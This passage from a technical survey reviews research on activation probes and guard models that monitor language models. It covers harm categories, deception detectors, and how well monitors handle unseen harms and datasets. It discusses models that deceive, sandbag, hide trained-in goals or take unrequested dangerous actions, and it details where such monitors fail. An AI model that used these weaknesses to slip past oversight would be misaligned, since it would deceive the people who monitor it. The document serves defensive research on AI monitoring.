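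Chen and colleagues found that the facets specialised to some extent without category labels. When the researchers masked words in BeaverTails texts about child abuse, one facet responded most to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. This specialisation depended on an extra layer that turns activations into sparse features. Without that layer, individual facets responded to many categories.

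More facets helped only up to a point. For Ministral 8B, average accuracy across the BeaverTails categories rose from 76.8% with one facet to 82.5% with 40. The gains were smaller in the other two models. Accuracy stopped improving much after about 30 facets, and many facets rarely responded to anything. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, which used its detectors to train models to be less harmful, a single linear probe did about as well as 16 facets with nonlinear features.

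Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, combined learned facets with a fixed list by training a separate set of facets for each of the 14 BeaverTails categories. When the facets started from random directions, the best number per category in a small model ranged from 5 to 25. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and started the facets from clusters of unsafe examples in its features. With these starting points, two facets each were enough for 12 of the 14 categories in Qwen3.5 9B, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%.

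A monitor that checks for all 14 categories needs 28 facets, two for each, which is about as many as the 20 to 30 that the earlier method used for all the categories together. Uehara and colleagues present their result as a large saving, but they are comparing the facets for one category with the earlier total. The result is still useful to a designer who wants separate thresholds or only a few categories. The reported accuracies come from BeaverTails test data in the same style as the training data, so it is unclear how well the facets would work on harmful requests from other sources.

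## One label or many for deception

Deception is a cleaner test of broad and narrow labels than harmful requests are, because honest and dishonest answers can use the same words. A seller who says "I know of no problems with this car" is lying only if they know of one, such as a cracked engine. A designer can keep the text fixed and change only the circumstances that make it a lie. Deception also comes in many kinds, from white lies and flattery to forged evidence, so the designer must choose between one probe for all of them and one for each.

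### The same statement under two instructions

A common method is the instruction-pair probe, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) adapted from Zou and colleagues' work on honesty. The designer builds it as follows:

1. Write two system prompts (instructions that a model reads before a conversation). The default pair tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person making statements about the world.
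2. Insert the same statement as the model's reply under both prompts, for example "The blue whale is the largest mammal". The model processes these words as its own reply but doesn't choose them.
3. Store the activations for the reply's tokens, leaving out the last five. The remaining text often stops before the word that would make the statement true or false.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which prompt came first.

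If a statement adds the same vector t to the activations under either prompt, it cancels out of the difference of means:

(t + p_dishonest) − (t + p_honest) = p_dishonest − p_honest

The statement's topic and wording therefore can't help the probe much, so it has to rely on whatever the two prompts change. That may include an intention to deceive, but also playing a part or following an unusual instruction.

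The original paper reported that such a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it reduced recall to 73.2%, which is still good for a probe trained on such artificial data.

Other experiments suggest that the probe often detects the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted replies that stated no answer, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still distinguished instructions to be honest from instructions to lie.

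von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, gave models personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician and asked them factual questions. On Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-pair probe separated the personas' false answers from a normal assistant's true ones with an AUROC of 0.862. But the system prompt alone gave away the label, because every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed "You are a helpful assistant." When the researchers placed both answers after the persona prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

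In another of their tests, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The probe's AUROC was 0.170, so it usually rated the correct answer as more dishonest. It had apparently learned to associate dishonesty with disobedience. Von Klinski and colleagues fixed this in their own probe by adding questions where the system prompt requires a wrong answer, and labelling each answer by whether it is factually correct. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.976 when both answers were given under the persona prompt. This is the same remedy as adding near-misses to the comparison class of a harm probe.

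### One probe or sixteen

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether instruction pairs for particular kinds of deception work better than a general pair. They took 16 kinds from a published taxonomy, including bluffing, evasion, concealment, partial truth and overt lies. For each, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an honest and a dishonest prompt. The pair for partial truth, for example, tells the model either to give the complete truth or to leave out important details. They also included seven control pairs for behaviour such as joking, and 34 pairs that phrased the general contrast in different ways.

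The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of prompt pair, training facts, layer and tokens. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC each design choice explained, and repeated the analysis on a larger model.

| Design choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
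| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. The small share for training facts is weak evidence for this, because the method uses each fact under both prompts, which cancels most of its effect. The large share for prompts shows that the wording of the contrast matters a great deal, but that would also be true if the probes had learned obedience or role-play. In either case, writing better prompt pairs will probably help designers more than collecting more facts.

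They then tested the probes on ten datasets of Gemma's own responses. These include games in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood, tests on which it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), and several parts of MASK, a benchmark of scenarios that give a model a reason to lie. The general pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using separate validation examples, reached 0.721. Picking the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

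| Dataset | General pair | Best type-specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The largest gain came from a pair about giving convenient answers under pressure. In one known-facts scenario, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems in the 737 MAX. The general probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. This fits von Klinski and colleagues' results on disobedience and would explain an AUROC below 0.5.

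The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic as a forecast because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winning probe by its score on the same data. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors, the top scorer would on average score 1.77 standard errors above its true performance. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07, and luck could add 0.13. The real inflation is smaller because all the probes score the same responses and most of the datasets are larger.

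In the first of two checks, Natarajan and colleagues created a synthetic dataset for each kind of deception by telling Gemma to engage in it or not, with different wording from the training prompts, so they knew in advance which probe matched. The matching probe beat the general probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in eight, compared with about three expected by chance. This supports matching probes to types, but not strongly. Many of the probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, so a high score on those types is little evidence for the match. The support is also limited because the synthetic deception came from instructions, as the training examples did.

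In the second check, Natarajan and colleagues split each real dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. But choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the deception in question, and a designer who has those could train on them instead. For comparison, they trained probes on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest, reaching an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

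Sixteen labels may also be more than Gemma's activations support. The researchers grouped the 16 probes by how similarly they scored the test responses and found four clusters. One cluster contained the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, with an average correlation of 0.85, while the probe for counterfeit evidence was in a cluster by itself. A designer who wanted specialised probes might start with four, one for each cluster.

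### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* studies the question using labelled examples instead of instruction pairs. It covers five kinds of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical, logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring) and ethical. Each dataset contains true and false statements, or right and wrong judgements, placed in the model's reply.

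Two further datasets cover lying in a social context. For sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked the model science questions to find out what it believed. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer, and counted a lie when the model switched to an expert's answer that it had first judged wrong. For expectation-inverted lying, the user asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted a true statement as a lie.

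On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. They scored about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, little better than guessing. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it tended to rank true and false statements backwards, partly because its training labels mark true statements as lies.

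Yet one linear probe trained on all the domains together worked well on each, about as well as the best separate probes. A single direction may therefore cover two domains even when a probe trained on one fails on the other.

The gap between sycophancy and factual truth also depends on how developers train the model. Probes for factual truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, before instruction training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A designer who merges the two labels on a base model should check the result again on the chat version.

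### Why ordinary cosines mislead

The directions for most pairs of domains had cosine similarities near zero, even when the probes transferred almost perfectly. The reason is that a direction can have large weights on activation entries that hardly vary. Those weights change the cosine but barely affect any scores. The paper therefore uses the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

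cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

In words, it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose that activations have two uncorrelated entries, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the second with a standard deviation of 1. Probe A has the direction (1, 3) and probe B has (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. The covariance matrix multiplies the first entry's contribution by 100 and the second's by 1, which gives

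(100 − 9) / (100 + 9) = 0.83

The two probes give most texts similar scores because they use the first entry in the same way, and that entry varies ten times as much as the second.

This is the covariance-weighted cosine discussed earlier, which predicted transfer between domains with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, it always explained at least 95% of the variation in AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

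Some of this close fit is expected. The probe trained on the test domain separates its true and false statements almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's must separate them too. Because the measure also requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new domain, designers can use it to explain why a probe transfers, but not to predict whether one will work on an unlabelled kind of deception. It is more useful for deciding whether to merge categories that already have labels, and it would be worth using to recheck the harm categories that have low ordinary cosines with each other.

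### Erasing general and specific directions

The paper used two erasure methods to find out whether general and specific directions exist side by side. The first method repeatedly trains a probe and removes what it found:

1. Train a probe on all the domains together.
2. Subtract the part of every activation vector that lies along the probe direction, then train a new probe on what remains. Repeat until there are five general directions.
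3. Do the same for smaller groups of domains, to remove directions that only some of them share.
4. Train probes on each domain separately, using whatever information is left.

The first general direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain. The directions from the last step were still accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the others. Llama's activations therefore contain both general and domain-specific directions. The number of directions is less informative, because removing a probe's direction can leave part of the same signal behind, as it probably did in Shah and colleagues' experiment on 55 harms. Some of the specific directions may also reflect how each dataset phrases its false statements.

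The second method, LEACE, changes the activations as little as possible while removing everything a linear probe could use to separate true from false in one chosen domain. After each erasure, the researchers trained new probes on the other domains. Each probe still worked perfectly on the domain it was trained on and fell to chance on the erased one. The probes still transferred to some of the remaining domains but not others. The kinds of truth must therefore overlap in different ways, with some directions shared by three or four of them but not by all.

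### Why the two studies disagree

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that no single probe will catch every kind of deception, but *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes a single probe that did. The findings are compatible because the training data were so different. Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes only on artificial pairs and tested them on ten new datasets. The joint probe in the other study was trained on labelled examples from every domain used to test it.

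A joint probe can succeed even if the kinds of deception have nothing in common. Suppose flattery raises the first activation entry by 5 and concealment raises the second by 5, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each. A probe along the direction (1, 1) detects both. Its separation on each is 5/√2 ≈ 3.5 instead of 5, but the AUROC is still 0.99. But if bluffing raises only a third entry, the probe will miss it. A joint probe's success on familiar kinds therefore doesn't show that it has learned a general concept of deception, and the paper warns that new kinds may evade broadly trained detectors.

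Training a probe on several kinds of lie doesn't always help it detect new ones. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) added examples of fabrication, omission, exaggeration or a mixture of all three to a probe's training data. They tested the resulting probes on four other datasets at two depths in a model, and the mixture was never the best choice. They used 1,000 added examples, so the mixture presumably had fewer of each kind. They also didn't test whether the differences were significant.

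In one test dataset, models deny knowing dangerous information that they do know. A probe trained on that dataset scored about 0.95 on it, while nearly every other probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19. The lies were easy to detect with the right training examples, but probes trained on other data tended to rate them as less deceptive than honest answers.

The most favourable evidence for one label comes from much broader data. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) collects 163,016 conversations from 28 sources and labels each one only for whether the last reply is a knowing falsehood. In many, the last reply answers a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The data include all four combinations of an honest or dishonest first answer with an honest or dishonest reply to the question. "Yes" is true after an honest first answer and false after a dishonest one, so the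 probe can't rely on that word or on the first answer alone.

Probes trained on this collection also detected lies about hidden goals that researchers had trained into a model, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. This is impressive because the same denial could be true for one model and false for another. But the best probes were small neural networks that read several layers and many tokens, so the result doesn't show that a single linear direction would be enough. When Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the size of the training set, they drew equally from all 28 sources, so their results show that more examples help but don't show whether more kinds of examples would.

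### Lying on instruction and lying unprompted

Most training data for deception probes come from models told to lie, but developers worry mostly about spontaneous lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. In both settings, the system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user asked about that fact. The instructed version told the model to be honest or deceptive. The spontaneous version only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a language model then judged whether its answer was deceptive.

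The deception directions in the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. Detection transferred better one way than the other:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

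Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them can easily find the obvious ones too. Another explanation is that a probe can succeed on the instructed data by recognising the instruction to deceive, but can't use this shortcut on the spontaneous data, where honest and deceptive replies follow the same kinds of prompt.

Performance dropped far more with narrow labels than with a broad one when classifiers moved from instructed to spontaneous deception. Luikham also trained classifiers to choose between fabrication, omission and honesty. The one trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. It labelled nearly all honest replies correctly, but it also labelled most spontaneous deception honest. This evidence comes from a single model, but it suggests that a designer who has only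 instructed examples should probably use one broad label.

A high overall score can hide the difference between a detector's performance on instructed deception and on spontaneous deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for its detector on Llama 3.3 70B, but notes that this figure combines both kinds.

Lies that models have been trained to tell are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as deliberately failing mathematics questions in English, and checked in the models' written reasoning that they knew what they were hiding. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies classified correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Two earlier detectors scored 0.52 and 0.50, and a new probe that reads the answer to a follow-up question scored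 0.65. A later result from Hollinsworth and colleagues in the same setting suggests that much of this failure came from narrow training data or simple probes, rather than from the lack of a signal to detect.

### What belongs in the class

Before choosing between one label and many, a designer has to define deception, and researchers disagree about it. Suppose that a user tells a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the model then makes a statement about whales. Three of the methods above label the statement differently:

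| Statement | Instruction pairs | von Klinski and colleagues | Expectation-inverted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | deceptive | honest | deceptive |
| False | deceptive | deceptive | honest |

Low transfer between datasets can therefore come from conflicting labels as well as from differences inside the model.

Role-play causes the sharpest disagreement. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, meaning systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They doubt that playing a deceptive character qualifies, since an actor doesn't try to fool the audience. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer but surrounded it with descriptions of the agent's rigid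 posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story.

von Klinski and colleagues include role-played falsehoods. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. This is sensible for a monitor that protects users from misinformation. It is a poor fit for one that looks for models scheming against their developers, since it would flag every villain in a story.

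Hollinsworth and colleagues restrict the class to known falsehoods, which avoids having to prove intent but doesn't settle how to label fiction. Smith and colleagues point out that one could call everything in a story false, or say that fiction isn't the sort of thing that can be false. A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had trouble getting it to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

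These definitions can change a monitor's measured performance without any change to the monitor. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 replies, 20 are lies to real users and 500 are fiction in which a character says something false. A probe flags 15 of the lies, 300 of the fictional replies and 20 other replies.

| Fiction | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
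| Counts as deceptive | 61% | 0.2% | 94% |
| Counts as honest | 75% | 3.2% | 4% |
| Left out of the test | 75% | 0.2% | 43% |

The second row applies to a company that wants to catch real lies and whose users write stories. Natarajan and colleagues found that their general probe flagged many innocent pieces of fiction. Setting the threshold on ordinary requests may not reveal this problem. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), for example, set its threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate on 10,000 examples from Alpaca. A designer who excludes fiction from deception should include plenty of fiction among the honest examples and check the false-positive rate on fiction separately.

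Leaving omission out of the deception label makes a monitor look more precise, but the monitor misses more deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude statements that are misleading but true, and they estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification caught 56.8% of its targets at a 2% false-positive rate. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% of a broader set. Because the two figures cover different targets, they don't show that the narrow probe would catch more deception overall.

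Counting omission as deception brings in many doubtful cases, since every short answer leaves something out. Luikham's judging model sometimes marked a reply as an omission because it lacked details the user hadn't needed. Some of the spontaneously deceptive replies in *Scaling Trends* disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the honest ones do. A probe trained on such labels would tend to flag replies that are just brief.

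Yet omission may be how models deceive most often when nobody tells them to. In Luikham's spontaneous scenarios, the judge's average score was 50 out of 100 for omission and 6 for fabrication. Asking the model whether it left out anything important can catch some of these cases while keeping the narrower definition. If the model knowingly left something important out and answers "no", it has stated a falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues use follow-up questions this way to monitor agents, although in long tasks they needed a very specific question to avoid false alarms.

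## Detecting kinds of harm that were not in the training labels

No list of harms is complete, so users will sometimes ask for help with something that no annotator labelled. To estimate how a monitor would cope, a researcher can remove one category from the training data, train the monitor on the rest, and measure its recall on the removed category. Low recall means little by itself, since some harms are hard to detect even with training. The more useful figure is

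cost of leaving a category out = recall with it in training − recall without it

with both monitors set to the same false-positive rate. Suppose that a monitor trained on hacking, fraud and threats catches 40% of stalking requests. If a second monitor that also trained on stalking catches 45%, the missing labels cost only five points, and most of the misses have another cause.

Many harmful texts belong to more than one category, so a researcher who tries to remove stalking from the training data by deleting only the texts with that main label may leave many examples under "threats". The remaining harmless texts matter too. If harmless questions about finding a lost relative's address keep their label of 0, and no harmful texts about finding addresses remain, the monitor may learn that requests for addresses are harmless. Its recall on stalking could then be lower than if it had seen no texts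 about finding addresses.

### Leaving out a topic

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) ran this test on LEG, a small guard model that also marks the words that explain its decision. They removed four randomly chosen WildGuardMix topics from the training data, trained LEG on the rest with the usual safe and unsafe labels, and compared it with a version trained on all the data.

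| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic left out | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% | 97% → 100% |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98% → 98% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% | 82% → 80% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% | 77% → 45% |

The last column assumes that each topic's test set contains only unsafe prompts, because WildGuardMix assigns these topics to unsafe prompts. Precision is then 100%, and recall is F1 / (2 − F1). Under this assumption, leaving out copyright lowered recall by 32 points, and LEG missed more than half of the copyright requests. Islam and Surdeanu call the F1 of 62.2% reasonable for an unseen topic, but it would probably be too low for a provider worried about copyright.

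The LEG paper concludes that LEG learned general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of words tied to particular topics. The results for violence, disinformation and fraud support this, but closely related categories remained in the training data. WildGuardMix has a second category about misinformation, "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation", which was kept. So were hate speech and toxic language, which probably share some vocabulary with violence. Apart from copyright, no category concerns intellectual property. A request to reproduce a novel also contains few of the usual signs of harm, since nobody in it gets hurt or deceived.

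The experiment shows that a monitor can detect harm on a topic it has no labels for when it has labels for similar topics. It is weaker evidence about harms unlike anything on the list, because copyright was the only such topic among the four. The scores also don't account for false positives, since a model that flagged every prompt would score 100% on all four topics. The fully trained version of LEG flagged only 5.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but there is no matching figure for the version trained without the four topics.

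### Leaving out a dataset

The prompts in the LEG test all came from WildGuardMix, so the style and the labelling policy stayed the same when the topic changed. Researchers more often hold out a whole dataset, which changes the style, the source, the annotators and usually the mix of harms.

LEG's scores fell further in that kind of test. The mid-sized version, trained on WildGuardMix, had an F1 of 87% on WildGuardMix, 82% on Aegis 2.0 and 55% on ToxicChat. The same model trained on ToxicChat reached only 69% there, so the change of source accounts for about 13 of the 32 points lost. The rest of the drop is because ToxicChat is a harder test for this model.

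*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of probes on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. It uses about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless text such as office emails. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, and trained logistic-regression probes in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes to both the training and the test data. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Fomin trains a probe on 16 datasets and tests it on the seventeenth, repeating this for each dataset.

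On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with datasets held out. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. It varied much more between individual datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one collection of jailbreaks and hijacked instructions, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another mixed collection. With the tool-injection dataset InjecAgent held out, the probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model caught none.

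A likely cause is that 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A probe can then do well in cross-validation by recognising the dataset, a shortcut like the phrasing ones described earlier. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 89% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

Removing the shortcut is much harder. Fomin tried seven remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and deleting the 16 directions in activation space that best identify the source. None raised accuracy on held-out datasets by more than 0.7 points, and deleting the directions lowered it by 1.75. That deletion raised recall on one set of email injections by 21 points but cut recall on InjecAgent by 34. Some information about a prompt's source seems to lie along the same directions as information about harm, so a designer can't delete the first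 without losing some of the second.

The gap of 8 to 16.5 points may overstate how much worse the probes rank unfamiliar prompts. A dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the predictions for all 17 held-out datasets. The pooled AUROC therefore compares malicious prompts scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. If leaving out a dataset shifts all of a probe's scores up or down, the pooled AUROC falls even when that probe still ranks prompts well. Such a shift would be a problem for a deployed monitor with a fixed threshold, but resetting the threshold might fix it.

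### Class averages and fitted boundaries

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, avoided this problem by calculating a separate AUROC for each held-out benchmark. They used seven safety benchmarks, including BeaverTails, ToxicChat and XSTest, and nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. They also compared two ways to score each layer's activations, projecting them onto the difference of means and fitting a logistic-regression boundary. In both cases, a final logistic regression combines the scores from all layers.

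Geometry-Lite, the paper's own method, calculates three scores at each layer: the distance to each class average, the similarity to the nearest training examples, and the position relative to a fitted boundary. It then uses 39 numbers to summarise the scores across the layers.

| Method | AUROC, all benchmarks in training | AUROC, test benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, fitted boundary | 0.941 | 0.842 |
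| All layers, class averages | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| All layers, fitted boundaries | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 |

Fitted boundaries clearly did better than class averages on familiar benchmarks, but class averages did just as well on unfamiliar ones. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the first comes from one mixed test set and the second averages seven separate scores, so the change in how the methods compare with each other is more informative than how far each method's score fell.

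Sim and Park also measured the distance between the two classes, in units of the spread within each class. On the training benchmarks, boundaries fitted with logistic regression separated the classes by 2.7 units, compared with 1.0 for the difference of means. On new benchmarks, logistic regression kept an average of 43% of its separation, while the difference of means lost none on average. This makes sense if logistic regression gains much of its extra separation from details specific to the training benchmarks.

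However, class averages did not always do better than fitted boundaries. Their AUROC was higher with ToxicChat held out (0.877 compared with 0.799) but lower with DoNotAnswer held out (0.868 compared with 0.933). Fomin also tested a method that measures the distance to each class average, adjusted for the covariance of the activations. It was 76.0% accurate on held-out datasets, while logistic regression was 81.8% accurate. On a large set of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, the figures were 32% and 63%, respectively. Designers should therefore try both methods on held-out data instead of assuming that the simpler one will transfer better.

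### Separating the harm from its source

When a probe fails on a held-out dataset, the cause could be an unfamiliar harm, an unfamiliar style or a different labelling policy. The seven benchmarks in Sim and Park's test overlap in the harms they cover, so most kinds of harm in the held-out benchmark probably also appeared in training. Their results therefore provide a lot of evidence about how probes perform on a new source, but little about how they perform across the boundaries between harm categories.

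Fomin came closer to separating the two by also removing every dataset of a given type. The table compares accuracy on the same prompts in both tests.

| Type of prompt | One dataset left out | All datasets of the type left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Injections hidden in other text | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless text | 94.2% | 90.5% |

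The probe detected plain harmful requests much better when its training data included requests of that type. The two datasets of this type, AdvBench and HarmBench, have similar activations, so training on one helps the probe detect the other. When training includes neither, the probe misses more than half of the plain harmful requests, possibly because it has seen many plain requests labelled harmless and few labelled harmful.

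Including other datasets of the same type in training made almost no difference for jailbreaks and injections. On one set of email injections, recall rose by 9.9 points when Fomin removed the other injection datasets. The name of a category is therefore a poor guide to which examples will help a probe detect others. For example, a probe trained on injections in tool results can learn something that doesn't help with injections in emails, though a designer may class both as "prompt injection."

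These types are forms of attack, though, not subjects. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain requests about weapons, fraud and hacking, and Fomin removed all of them together, so the experiment can't show whether a probe trained on fraud would catch threats.

A researcher would need to vary both the harm category and the data source to separate their effects. For example, the researcher could train a probe on WildGuardMix without fraud, then test it on fraud and hate speech from both WildGuardMix and BeaverTails. Results on hate speech from BeaverTails would show how much a new source alone lowers recall, and results on fraud from WildGuardMix would show how much a new harm alone lowers it. Fraud from BeaverTails would show whether the two effects add up or make each other worse.

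Another gap is the effect of merging or splitting harm labels. LEG, Geometry-Lite and Fomin's probes all use one harmful label and vary which texts are in training. To measure the effect of the labels themselves, a researcher would have to train the same kind of probe twice on the same texts, once with a shared label for all the harms and once with a label for each. Both versions would need the same comparison class and the same joint false-positive rate, and the researcher would then compare their recall on a harm absent from both. Kakkar and colleagues' experiment with 16 labels and then two comes close, but they scored each version on its own set of labels, so the scores don't show which version would flag more harmful text. The expected gain on unseen harms from merging therefore still rests mainly on calculation rather than experiment.

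### Training on one task and testing on another

A guard model's prompt can include a definition of a new harm, which gives the model an advantage in detecting harms absent from training. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) studied how much this helps. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models to give single-token answers to yes-or-no questions about a text. One training set had about 50,000 synthetic conversations, labelled for whether the user wanted help with cyber harm. Others covered chemical weapons and an unrelated task, judging whether a film review was positive.

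They then asked a different question about a different kind of text. The new texts were records of AI agents doing coding jobs, and the model had to decide whether the agent had done something dangerous that nobody requested. They measured transfer as

(AUROC after training on cyber harm − AUROC before training) / (AUROC after training on agent records − AUROC before training)

Training on cyber harm gave 75% of the improvement that training on the target task gave. The cyber data transferred best and was also the closest to the target task.

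Combining the two kinds of data worked better still. Martin and Roger kept the agent records fixed and added increasing numbers of cyber conversations, changing the question in the prompt to match each example. Performance on agent records was still improving at 14 cyber conversations per agent record. A designer with few examples of a new harm can therefore probably benefit from adding many examples of a related harm, at least when the prompt specifies which question the model should answer.

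However, the fine-tuned models sometimes ignored the prompt. After training on "Is this a cyber attack?", a model also flagged chemical harms and misinformation, which the question didn't cover. Martin and Roger call this overflowing. They call a second failure sticking. When asked whether the user in a cyber conversation was French, the model tended to answer yes if the conversation was harmful, even though it had answered correctly before training. Further training on general instructions largely fixed both problems and only slightly reduced performance on the original task.

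Flagging harms outside its label is a fault in a monitor that should flag only cyber attacks, but it would help a monitor meant to catch unfamiliar harms. It also suggests that the model learned something broader than the label's name. The policy behind the label included scams, stalking, harassment and the sale of stolen credit cards, so some of the "cyber" examples were already close to other kinds of harm.

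It is unclear how much these results apply to probes, which have no prompt and can't change the model's activations. The experiments used one family of models. Even training on film reviews improved performance on one unrelated test, partly because the untrained model's scores on it were badly calibrated.

### What working monitors cover

Three recent probes for production use each cover a narrow class of harm. The high-stakes probe of McKenzie and colleagues, a research system, is much broader. It would probably flag the earlier question about a missed dose of a blood thinner, a kind of question that most lists of harms leave out.

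| Monitor | Harmful class | Source of labels | Difficult harmless cases | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | a fine-tuned Claude classifier | scientific requests | the full system flags 0.05% of traffic |
| Kramár and colleagues | cyber misuse in users' prompts | cybersecurity experts, plus generated conversations | security questions that resemble attacks | misses 8.6% of short attacks, flags 6.7% of difficult harmless prompts |
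| Alfano and colleagues | cyber misuse by users or AI agents | language models applying a written policy | defensive and authorised security work | catches 93.1% of harmful passages, flags 5.4% of harmless sessions |
| McKenzie and colleagues | high-stakes conversations | GPT-4o | everyday questions with words such as "emergency" | AUROC above 0.91 on new data, recall of 43% at 1% false positives |

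The results show how each designer's choices affect what the figures mean. We can't use them to rank the monitors, because each monitor has its own test data, threshold and unit of measurement.

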